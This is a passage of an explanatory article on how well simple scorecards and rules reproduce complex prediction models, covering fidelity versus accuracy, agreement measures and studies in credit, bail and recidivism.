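# How much of an AI model's judgment survives when it is reduced to rules people can check

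## What is compressed, and how the loss is measured

Banks, online platforms and AI companies use trained models to score loan applicants, texts, faces and chatbot answers. Such a model learns from past cases how to combine many inputs into a score, ranking or verdict, which is the model's judgment. A model is a black box when people cannot read it and follow how it gets from its inputs to its verdict. Researchers have tried to restate such judgments as rules made of a few conditions that a person can check. These rules leave something out, in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may predict real outcomes less well than the model does, and they may give different verdicts from the model.

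Consumer credit supplies a concrete case. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, took a public set of 395,492 loans, about a tenth of which ended in default, and fitted an equation that predicts default from 42 inputs. Anyone may inspect the equation, but few people would care to work through it for even one borrower. In its place the three researchers derived several shorter forms. One is a scorecard, a list of yes-or-no conditions, each worth a whole number of points, with a threshold on the total:

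- total interest received is high: 5 points
- total payment is low: 5 points
- time since the last payment is long: 2 points
- last payment is low: 2 points
- income is high: 1 point
- time since the loan began is short: 1 point
- outstanding principal is low: 1 point

A loan with at least 11 of the 17 points counts as a likely default. "High" and "low" mean above and below the median for loans in the training data. Most of these inputs exist only once a borrower has begun to repay, so the card is for classifying existing loans, not new applications.

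### What makes a rule checkable

A clerk who has the loan file and the seven medians can apply this card by hand. Each line is a criterion, a stated condition that the clerk can check by looking up one number, and the rest is addition. The card also makes oddities easier to spot. It counts a high income towards default, which a credit officer may well want to question but could easily overlook among 42 exponents.

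An explanation's length matters in its own right. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), which proposes models that are part readable sum and part black box, reports a survey in which people found a linear model with 14 inputs harder to understand than an explanation with seven items, even though a black box supplied a tenth of the prediction in the shorter one. Ratings of the shorter explanation fell when the black box's share rose to 40 percent. The survey measured how easy the explanations felt, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether people could use them.

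A short list can still fail if nobody can tell whether a given case meets its items. For example, a rubric (a set of criteria in ordinary language for grading answers) may have only three lines, but if one of them is "the answer is helpful", the grader still has to decide most of the original question.

### Criteria, combination rule and executor

The judgment in a set of rules can come from the choice of criteria or from the combination rule, which turns the verdicts on each criterion into an overall verdict. It can also come from the executor, which is the person, program or language model that applies the rules to a case.

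Lumadjeng and her co-authors also derived a tally from the same equation. It uses the scorecard's seven conditions without the points and flags a loan when at least six hold. Suppose a loan meets only three conditions: high interest received, a low total payment and a high-income borrower. The scorecard gives it 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points and flags it, but the tally counts only three conditions and does not flag it. Since both methods use the same conditions, the results differ only because of how the conditions are combined.

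The executor adds almost nothing when the rules need only medians and a pencil, but it can add a good deal when they apply to text. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model for each of six yes-or-no text tasks, including spam, toxicity and sarcasm, and approximated its verdicts with a weighted sum of yes-or-no variables. Each variable is named after a word, such as "bad" or "amazing", and counts as present when that word ranks high in a readout of the classifier's internal activations, whether or not the word occurs in the text. With sixteen variables, the rules matched the classifier on 88.8 percent of texts on average.

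The researchers then kept the variables and rules fixed and trained a small separate model to fill in the variables from the text alone. Agreement with the classifier rose to 91.1 percent, and to 93.3 percent when the small model was also trained on the classifier's verdicts. The second gain arose because the small model's departures from the original variables tended to push the total towards the classifier's verdict, not because it filled in the variables more correctly. Some of the judgment had therefore moved from the written rule into the small model, where an auditor who reads only the rule would not find it. The same could happen when an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade answers, applies a rubric.

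### Reasons for one decision and rules for all of them

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) separates explaining a whole model from explaining one of its outcomes. American credit law deals with single outcomes. A creditor who turns down an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that this requirement still stands, although the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and narrowed other parts of the rule in 2026.

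Such a notice may be entirely accurate about one applicant but not help anyone predict the decision on the next, because it has no thresholds or weights and doesn't cover someone who shares only one of the reasons. Two common ways of checking the notice can also disagree. The sufficiency test keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and measures whether the model's score stays about the same. The comprehensiveness test removes those inputs and measures whether the score drops. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. A notice that lists only the bankruptcy passes the sufficiency test, since the bankruptcy alone is enough for rejection, but fails the comprehensiveness test, since the missed payment would have led to rejection anyway. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations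 in opposite orders, and they argue that the test must be chosen according to the notice's purpose.

To say that a set of rules covers all of a model's decisions is a larger claim, because the same rules must also work on cases nobody has seen yet. Such rules are also simpler to test, by running them and the model on the same cases and counting how often they agree.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Rules built to imitate a more complex model are called a surrogate for it. Two counts measure how well the surrogate performs. Let x be a case drawn from a population, and let y be its true outcome or the label used as the reference.

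Fidelity: F = Pr[rule(x) = model(x)]

Accuracy: A = Pr[rule(x) = y]

Measuring fidelity doesn't require outcomes, so a lender can compute it on this morning's applications, years before anyone knows who will repay. But it is always measured on a particular set of cases, and a surrogate that agrees with the model on a thousand test cases may still disagree on the next one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that most surrogates have to agree with the model only on a finite set of examples, while a stricter family guarantees the same output for every possible input in the domain.

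Equal accuracy does not show that a rule captures what a model does. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, and the model and the rule are each right on 800 of them. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the model and the rule agree when both are right or both are wrong, and disagree when exactly one is wrong. Each makes 200 errors. If they share k of these, each makes 200 − k errors that the other does not, so they disagree on 2(200 − k) applications and agree on 600 + 2k.

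If the model and the rule make the same errors, k is 200 and they agree on all 1,000 applications. If they share no errors, they agree on only 600, and the rule gives the other 400 applicants the opposite verdict. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the general limits. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum is larger).

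The agreement expected from two unrelated predictors lies between these limits. If the errors were independent, the model and the rule would both be wrong on about 40 applications and would agree on 680. This chance level rises with accuracy, because two accurate predictors are both right most of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) observes that two independent models with 90 percent accuracy agree on at least 81 percent of cases.

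High fidelity limits a rule's accuracy more tightly than equal accuracy limits its fidelity. A rule with 95 percent fidelity can be at most 5 percentage points more or less accurate than the model, because only the cases where they disagree can create a difference. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, the rule must be right between 75 and 85 percent of the time.

Neither count measures whether the rules rely on the same grounds as the model. If postcode and income are correlated in a town, a rule based on postcode may match nearly every verdict of a model that relies on income. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether openly available language models can stand in for closed ones in interpretability research, finds that agreement on predictions does not imply agreement on which parts of the input drove them. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level at which it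 will be used.

### When one verdict is common

Suppose that a model flags one loan in ten, close to the actual default rate in the loan data. A card with the single line "never flag" would agree with the model on 90 percent of loans without consulting any input. Raw fidelity therefore flatters any rule for a rare verdict. The remedy is to measure from the agreement F0 that one reaches by always giving the model's commonest verdict:

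Corrected fidelity = (F − F0) / (1 − F0)

The "never flag" card now gets 0. A rule that agrees with the model on 95 percent of loans gets (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.50, halfway between a constant answer and perfect imitation. A rule that does worse than the constant answer gets a negative score.

The correction can reverse a comparison. In the text tasks of Gao and colleagues, the two verdicts were nearly balanced, so a constant answer matched only 50.0 to 57.2 percent of the classifier's verdicts. Their average agreement with sixteen variables was 88.8 percent, which corresponds to a corrected fidelity between 0.74 and 0.78. The loan rule had higher agreement, at 95 percent, but a corrected fidelity of only 0.50.

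Cohen's kappa, first used to measure agreement between human raters, instead subtracts the agreement expected from two independent raters who give each verdict as often as the model and the rule do. If the model and the rule each flag 100 of 1,000 loans and agree on 950, the chance level is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.72. The earlier correction gave 0.50 for the same 950 agreements. Counting agreement separately for each verdict avoids the choice of baseline. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, records this practice. In this example, the rule repeats 875 of the model's 900 passes but only 75 of its 100 flags, and the 75 percent matters most to someone auditing the flags.

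### Measures for scores and rankings

Many models give a score and leave the threshold to the user. The usual measure of a score's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the comparison between a rule and a model should start there:

Share of AUC gain = (AUC of rule − 0.5) / (AUC of model − 0.5)

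In *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), rules with at most five inputs and small whole-number weights averaged an AUC of 0.87 over 22 datasets, against 0.92 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the rules kept 0.37 / 0.42, or 88 percent, of the forests' improvement over chance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports results for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The mean AUC was 0.672 for a small set of named features and 0.766 for a black-box reward model, a model trained on such preferences to score answers. These means give a share of 65 percent, but the paper reports 67 percent, probably because it calculates the share for each dataset before averaging.

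Both AUCs in this formula are calculated against the true outcome or label, so the share measures relative accuracy. Even with a share of 100 percent, the rule and the model may rank different people high. The share also depends on the quality of the model. If a weak model has an AUC of 0.60, a rule with an AUC of 0.58 has a share of 80 percent.

To compare the rule with the model's scores themselves, one can fit the best prediction of the score from the criteria and compute R-squared:

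R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the model's scores)

If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the prediction from the criteria has a root-mean-square error of 5, R² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. This R² measures fidelity to the model, and *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much fidelity can differ from accuracy. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reproduced a neural network's output with an R² of 0.92. The network's R² against the true costs was 0.87, while the surrogate's was only 0.67. A linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. The 8% of variation that the surrogate missed evidently included much of what made the network accurate. The experiment is small, but one counterexample is enough to show that a close copy of a good model need not be a good predictor.

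Where only the order of cases matters, as when a lender reviews the riskiest loans first, Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

If the model ranks four applicants A, B, C, D and the rule ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The loan scorecard has only 18 possible totals for hundreds of thousands of loans, so ties are common. Lumadjeng and her co-authors therefore use tau-b, a variant whose denominator adjusts for ties.

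### Why the percentages do not line up

These measures have a family resemblance. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, sets out a general form under the name of completeness, which economists use to judge how much of the predictable variation a theory captures:

Completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the simple model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

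Corrected fidelity, R² and the share of AUC gain all measure how much the rules reduce error compared with a naive guess, as a fraction of the largest possible reduction. Corrected fidelity counts each disagreement with the black box as an error, uses the most common verdict as the naive guess, and takes zero as the lowest possible error. R² uses squared distance from the black box's scores as the error and the mean of those scores as the naive guess. The share of AUC gain uses 1 − AUC as the error and takes the black box's own AUC as the best achievable.

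So each percentage is a share of a different gap. For corrected fidelity and R², 100% means imitating the model perfectly, while for the share of AUC gain it means predicting the outcome as well as the model does, which may not be very well. The units also differ, since corrected fidelity counts verdicts, R² uses squared errors in points, and AUC compares pairs of cases. Kendall's tau has a different scale as well, because a reversed pair counts twice, as a lost agreement and as a disagreement.

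The same rule can appear to keep 74, 83, 87 or 100 percent of a model, depending on the measure. On a second dataset, of 30,000 credit-card customers, Lumadjeng and her co-authors tested a rule that keeps the direction of each retained input's effect but discards its strength. On a logarithmic scale, the rule's scores had a correlation of 0.911 with the full equation's, which makes R² about 0.83. Tau-b was 0.744, which means that, ignoring ties, about 87 percent of pairs kept their order. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what share of flagged customers default as the threshold loosens. The rule scored 0.381 and the full equation 0.380.

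## When a few criteria predict as well as a complex model

The credit-card rule that kept only the direction of each input predicted default as well as the full equation. Psychologists had found the same pattern decades earlier, with human experts in place of the complex model. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas and concluded that the formulas predicted better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found no study from the next 25 years in which clinical judgment predicted better than a formula using the same coded inputs.

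### Linear formulas against experts

A linear formula multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Regression chooses the weights that best fit known outcomes. To see how much that choice matters, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried equal weights, random weights with only their signs fixed in advance, and weights that best reproduced the experts' own predictions. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome. The regression figures come from cases that weren't used to set the weights.

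| Outcome | Experts | Formula fitted to the experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

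The top row comes from Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality test. Only five of the 29 did better than equal weights, and none did better than regression.

The formulas fitted to the experts copied them imperfectly, yet on average they predicted outcomes better than the experts did. Goldberg and Dawes had attributed this to consistency, since a formula applies an expert's general policy without wavering from case to case. The results with random weights undercut the idea that the expert's policy matters. Formulas with random weights are just as consistent and keep only the signs from that policy, but they predicted about as well or better. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". On this evidence, the experts contributed knowledge of which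 inputs matter and in which direction.

Equal weights beat regression in three rows, partly because the regressions had little data. The grade predictions used ten inputs and 90 students, or nine students per input, and Dawes thought regression needs 15 or 20. Regression did much better than equal weights with 861 patients and 11 test scores. The faculty ratings are weak evidence about experts, because the admissions committee's scores were usable for only 23 of the 111 students.

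In a study of bankruptcy prediction, 43 loan officers each tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years. On average, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities would have classified 80 percent correctly.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a decision tree to the bail decisions of each of 21 magistrates in the county that includes Houston. Each tree was a branching series of yes-or-no questions, with at most five per case. For 17 of the magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of decisions. But the researchers had first removed the cases that no near-best tree got right, about 18 percent of the total. Counting those cases as misses would lower a match rate of 85 percent to roughly 70 percent for a typical magistrate.

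Manchanda and colleagues treat the removed cases as noise. Some clearly were, such as forms on which someone had ticked two incompatible boxes. Others depended on facts missing from the court data, such as how violent an assault had been. In those cases the magistrate was using judgment that the tree could not reproduce.

### From one attribute to a scorecard

Matching a trained model is harder than beating an unaided expert. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) compares single-attribute rules with C4, a leading program of the time for growing decision trees. Holte's program makes a candidate rule from each attribute by dividing its values into groups and giving each group its most common class. It keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Holte trained both programs on two-thirds of each of 16 datasets, tested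 them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

The one-attribute rules classified 80.2 percent of test cases correctly on average, and the trees 85.9 percent. Always choosing the most common class would have scored about 60 percent, so the rules achieved 78 percent of the trees' improvement over that baseline. Much of the remaining gap came from two datasets. On chess endgames, the rule scored 67.6 percent and the tree 99.2, and on soybean diseases they scored 81.0 and 97.5. Without these two datasets, the average gap falls from 5.7 points to 3.1.

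Some of the close results mean little, though, because a more complex model had hardly any room to improve on the constant answer. On the breast cancer and hepatitis data, the rule did worse than that answer, and even the tree did less than two points better.

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, the journal version of *Simple rules for complex decisions*, give a recipe for building scorecards with a few more inputs. First they turn every input into yes-or-no conditions, for example by cutting a continuous one into low, medium and high thirds. Then they follow three steps:

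1. **Select.** Add inputs one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the fit, until there are k of them.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression to those k inputs alone, with a penalty that pulls weak weights to zero.
3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest has size M, and round each to a whole number: points = round(M × weight / largest weight), where "largest" ignores the sign.

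Suppose a lender wants a card with at most 3 points per line, and the regression gives weights of 1.5 for a missed payment in the past year, 0.9 for debts above half of income, 0.6 for less than two years in the current job and 0.2 for renting. The lender doubles the weights so that the largest becomes 3, which gives 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.4. Rounding these gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so renting drops off the card.

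The card also creates ties. It gives 3 points both to an applicant who rents and has missed a payment and to one with heavy debts and a new job, although the regression scores the first 1.7 and the second 1.5.

Jung and colleagues tried the recipe on 21 public datasets with between 178 and 41,188 complete rows. Rules with five inputs and weights from −3 to 3 predicted as well as a logistic regression that used every input, 20 on average. Random forests still predicted better than the rules. The recipe's simplicity doesn't explain that gap, because a program that searched directly for the best whole-number weights, for up to six hours per dataset, reached the same mean accuracy as the recipe, 86 percent.

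The most detailed test concerned bail. The researchers had 165,000 non-violent cases from a large American city, where judges released 69 percent of defendants without bail. The automatic selection produced a card with five inputs, one of which was unstable housing. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only the two inputs that people generally accept as grounds for such a decision:

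| Age | Points | Missed court dates in the past | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

A judge who followed the card would release anyone with fewer than 3.5 points. A 40-year-old who had missed one court date would have 3 points and be released, while a 25-year-old with the same record would have 4 and face bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that the card would release 79 percent of defendants and that 13.0 percent would miss a court date, slightly below the actual rate of 13.3 percent. Random forests that used all 64 available inputs did almost exactly as well as the card.

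These are estimates because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges detained would have returned to court. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes with a regression, then tested how much the estimates would change if judges had responded to something missing from the records. A hidden trait that doubled the odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, typically moved the estimates by about half a percentage point. That is small compared with the drop in the number of people facing bail, but larger than the improvement from 13.3 to 13.0.

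### Reoffending and life outcomes

The best-known comparison of this kind involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reported that a linear formula with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS "with its 137 features". The two inputs were age and the number of previous convictions (*Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, Chicago Policy Review).

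The tool's maker, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 items serve a separate assessment of a defendant's needs. If so, Dressel and Farid matched a short formula with a shorter one, which is much less surprising. The company also suspected that they had built and tested their formula on the same data. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues fitted a regression to five facts about defendants from the same Florida county. It was right in 68 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. This supports the original finding but does not show whether such a formula would work in another county.

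*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review of recidivism studies, found that logistic regression performed similarly to more complex methods such as random forests.

Whether extra inputs help can depend on how performance is measured. Lin and colleagues also had two datasets with ten further facts about each person, including education, work and substance use. Adding these facts barely changed the regression's yes-or-no accuracy, because hardly anyone had an estimated risk above 50 percent and so the best guess for nearly everyone was "no". But it did improve how well the regression ranked people by risk, which would help an agency that can supervise only the riskiest half of its caseload.

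Complex models had far more data to use in the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a caregiver's layoff. A regression with four inputs did only somewhat worse.

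### Why so little is lost

Part of the explanation is that different weights often produce similar scores. Suppose two inputs, X and Y, are on a common scale, and one formula is X + 2Y while the other is 2X + Y. If the inputs are unrelated, the two scores still have a correlation of 0.80, as Dawes notes. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93. Accuracy therefore changes little near the best weights, a property that decision theorists call a flat maximum, but reversing the sign of a weight reduces accuracy far more than misjudging its size.

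Correlated inputs also explain why a few can stand in for many. A formula in Dawes's article gives the accuracy of an equally weighted sum. If each of M inputs has a correlation r with the outcome and c with every other input, then

correlation of the sum with the outcome = M × r / √(M + M(M − 1) × c)

Suppose each input has a correlation of r = 0.3 with the outcome and c = 0.5 with every other input. One input alone then has a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, five combined have 0.39, and fifty have only 0.42. If the inputs overlap less, so that c is 0.1, five have 0.57 and fifty have 0.87. A short list is therefore nearly as good as a long one when the inputs mostly carry the same information, as income, savings and house value tend to do.

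Jung and colleagues make a similar argument about rounding. They treat a scorecard's total as the full regression's score plus random error, and assume that both follow bell curves. Let g be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the regression's scores among people with the same outcome. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUC of card = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of regression) / √(1 + g) )

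Across the datasets, g averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.88. But the formula compares the card with a regression, so it does not account for patterns the regression misses.

Noise in the outcomes narrows the gap between models further. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a scorecard in 15 percent, and chance then reverses one outcome in five. An error rate of e becomes e + 0.2 × (1 − 2e), which is 23 percent for the model and 29 percent for the scorecard, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Each error rate is also harder to estimate, so it takes more test cases to tell the two apart.

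Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to simple models by a longer route as well. Their central notion is the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin θ of the best one's:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a model that does well on its training data often does worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this during testing switches to a simpler type of model, such as a shallower tree. Within a simpler type, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observe it in 19 datasets. When so many models are nearly as good as the best, some are likely to be even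 simpler.

This last step came from *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which treats a large Rashomon set as evidence that a simple, accurate model exists even before anyone has found it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, illustrates the idea with polynomials. If all the curves within a large enough region around a good, wiggly curve are also good, then at least one of them will be smoother and have fewer terms.

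The argument depends on simple models being able to predict nearly as well as complex ones, which is not guaranteed. Even when they can, the simple model may need more than a five-line card. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card as simple, including optimized decision trees and models that add up a separate curve for each input. Rudin thinks a plain linear formula is often too crude, since it must make risk rise or fall with age at a constant rate.

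Semenova and colleagues find that near-best models tend to disagree more about individual cases as noise increases. So when noise is high, rules that are as accurate as a particular model are even weaker evidence that the rules make the same judgments as the model.

### How large the gap is now

The evidence so far comes mostly from modest-sized tables whose columns people can already interpret. Jung and colleagues chose problems that people could plausibly learn to solve, and left out images. The complex models in these comparisons are also old. *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark of prediction methods for tables, shows a much wider gap between simple and complex models. A tuned linear model, averaged over several versions, had an Elo rating of 919, while the top method, a neural network, had 1,569. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 650-point difference means that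 the higher-rated method should win about 98 percent of the time. The linear model was not the best method on any dataset.

Because the number of wins doesn't show their margin, the benchmark also reports how far each method's error is above the lowest error any method achieved on the same data. On average, the best method's error was 30.6 percent lower than the linear model's and 6.4 percent lower than the neural network's. If error means 1 − AUC and the linear model has an AUC of 0.80, a 30.6 percent reduction gives the best method an AUC of about 0.86. But the measure is relative, so a fall from 2 percent error to 1 percent counts as a 50 percent reduction, and datasets with almost no noise can weigh heavily in the average.

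The results were still similar in November 2026. In *TabAbax* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the tuned and averaged linear model won 29 percent of its comparisons with other methods, and CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, won 56 percent.

These linear models use every column, so a card with five lines would probably fall further behind the complex models, though a readable model of another form might come closer. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores for seven tables. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another large collection of trees, scored 0.716. On a second, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on the second table, which suggests that logistic regression did badly there mainly because it is linear.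 However, a tree can have far too many branches for anyone to check.

It is hard to know beforehand which kind of readable model will suit a table of data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 methods for building readable models on 216 tables. For predicting a number, methods that add up a curve for each input and methods that search for a short equation usually performed best. For predicting a class, as in lending or bail, no method was consistently best, and measurable features of the data gave little guidance about which to choose. A lender therefore has to try several kinds and compare each with a strong black-box model on the same unseen cases.

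Rudin's claim that simple models lose little accuracy applies to tabular data with noisy outcomes, and it explicitly excludes most work on images and text. Whether a picture contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so there is little noise to narrow the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, and very complex networks dominate. The chess endgames in Holte's test also have little noise, because the rules of chess determine the answer.

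Images and text also lack inputs like those in Dawes's formulas, which worked because their inputs pushed the prediction in a consistent direction, as higher grades do for later success. A brighter pixel in one corner does not make a chair more likely in general, and the word "good" counts against a film if "not" comes before it. Someone has to turn the pixels or words into criteria that behave more like grades before a scorecard can weigh them. This difficulty remains even when the labels are noisy. People often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, yet the named features used by Movva and colleagues recovered only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

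## Removing inputs, weights and exact values one at a time

A five-line card has fewer inputs, rounder weights and coarser values than a complex model, so comparing the two doesn't show which of these differences reduces accuracy. To test these differences separately, Lumadjeng and colleagues fitted an equation to each of four financial datasets, removed one kind of information at a time, and compared each simplified version with both the real outcomes and the full equation. Two of the datasets are the loans and the credit-card customers described earlier. The other two contain 151,112 e-commerce records and 284,807 card payments, some of them fraudulent.

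### From one equation to a bare count

The equation multiplies all the inputs together, each raised to its own power:

z = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × xₘ^βₘ

The researchers rescale every input to run from 0.01 to 10.01, since fractional powers need positive numbers. An S-shaped function then turns z into a probability. When α is positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log z = log α + β₁ log x₁ + β₂ log x₂ + … + βₘ log xₘ

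On this scale the equation is linear. As an input increases, risk rises if the input's exponent is positive and falls if it is negative. The exponent's size gives the strength of the effect.

To shorten the equation, the researchers first drop the inputs with exponents closest to zero and leave the others unchanged. In their worked example, three inputs remain: credit utilization (the share of a credit limit in use) with an exponent of 1.4, months in employment with −0.9, and age with −0.4. They shorten this pruned equation further in three ways.

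The directional rule replaces every exponent with +1 or −1. It keeps the exact values but treats all effects as equally strong:

directional score = log(utilization) − log(months employed) − log(age)

This can change which of two people looks riskier. Suppose applicant A has rescaled values of 8 for utilization, 4 for employment and 5 for age, and applicant B has 4, 2 and 4. Without log α, the pruned equation gives A a score of 1.02 and B a score of 0.76, so A looks riskier. The directional rule ranks B as riskier, because B's score is 4 / (2 × 4) = 0.5 and A's is 8 / (4 × 5) = 0.4.

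The scorecard replaces each value with a yes-or-no condition, cut at the median of the training data, and turns the exponents into points:

points = the larger of 1 and round(5 × |exponent| / largest |exponent|)

High utilization is then worth 5 points, short employment 3 and low age 1. The tally uses the same conditions but gives each one point. An applicant with high utilization, short employment and an above-median age has a tally of 2 and a scorecard total of 8. In the example, the tally's threshold is 2 and the scorecard's is 6, so both rules flag this applicant.

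The points formula resembles the rounding recipe of Jung and colleagues, except that it never gives a condition zero points. On the loan card shown at the start, plain rounding would remove the line for outstanding principal, because its exponent is −0.12 and the largest exponent is 1.92.

### Which inputs can go

Lumadjeng and her co-authors prove a limit on how far pruning can move the score of any case:

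|change in log z| ≤ L × (sum of the sizes of the dropped exponents)

Here L is the largest absolute value of the logarithm of a rescaled input, about 4.6 for values between 0.01 and 10.01. If the dropped exponents add up to 0.1, log z changes by at most 0.46, so z changes by a factor of at most 1.6.

The limit explains why the inputs with the smallest exponents should be dropped first, but it's too loose to show how many can be dropped. If 35 inputs with exponents of 0.05 each were dropped, the limit would allow z to change by a factor of more than 3,000. The limit also assumes that every input can take its most extreme value. An input with a small exponent may affect the ranking more than one with a larger exponent if it varies a lot between borrowers and the other hardly varies. The researchers therefore chose the number of inputs by testing on held-out data.

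### What each step cost

Because defaults and frauds are fairly rare, the study measures accuracy by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, meaning actual defaults or frauds, and recall is the share of positive cases that the rule flags. As the rule flags more cases, recall rises and precision usually falls. PR-AUC is roughly the precision averaged over the points in the ranking where a positive case appears. If two of five loans default and a rule ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first default and 2/4 at the second, so PR-AUC is about 0.75. A random ranking scores about the share of positive cases, not 0.5.

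The table gives averages over five random splits of the data. Tau-b compares each form's ranking with the full equation's.

| Dataset and share of positives | Measure | Full equation | Pruned | Direction only | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, 10.1% | PR-AUC | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| | Tau-b | 1 | 0.846 | 0.568 | 0.206 | 0.196 |
| Credit-card default, 22.1% | PR-AUC | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
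| | Tau-b | 1 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.375 | 0.530 |
| E-commerce fraud, 9.4% | PR-AUC | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| | Tau-b | 1 | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Card fraud, 0.17% | PR-AUC | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| | Tau-b | 1 | 0.698 | 0.614 | 0.259 | 0.406 |

Cutting the loan equation from 42 inputs to about seven hardly changed its accuracy. The small loss is partly by design, since the researchers kept enough inputs to stay within 0.01 of the full equation's PR-AUC on validation data. The experiment showed how few inputs that takes. To check the choice of inputs, they also trained equations that kept only the largest exponents after every training step. These ended up with the same inputs on three datasets and nearly the same on the credit-card data, so the choice doesn't seem to depend on pruning after training.

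Removing the weights hurt performance a lot only on the loan data. It did no harm on the credit-card data, which is consistent with Dawes's results for equal weights.

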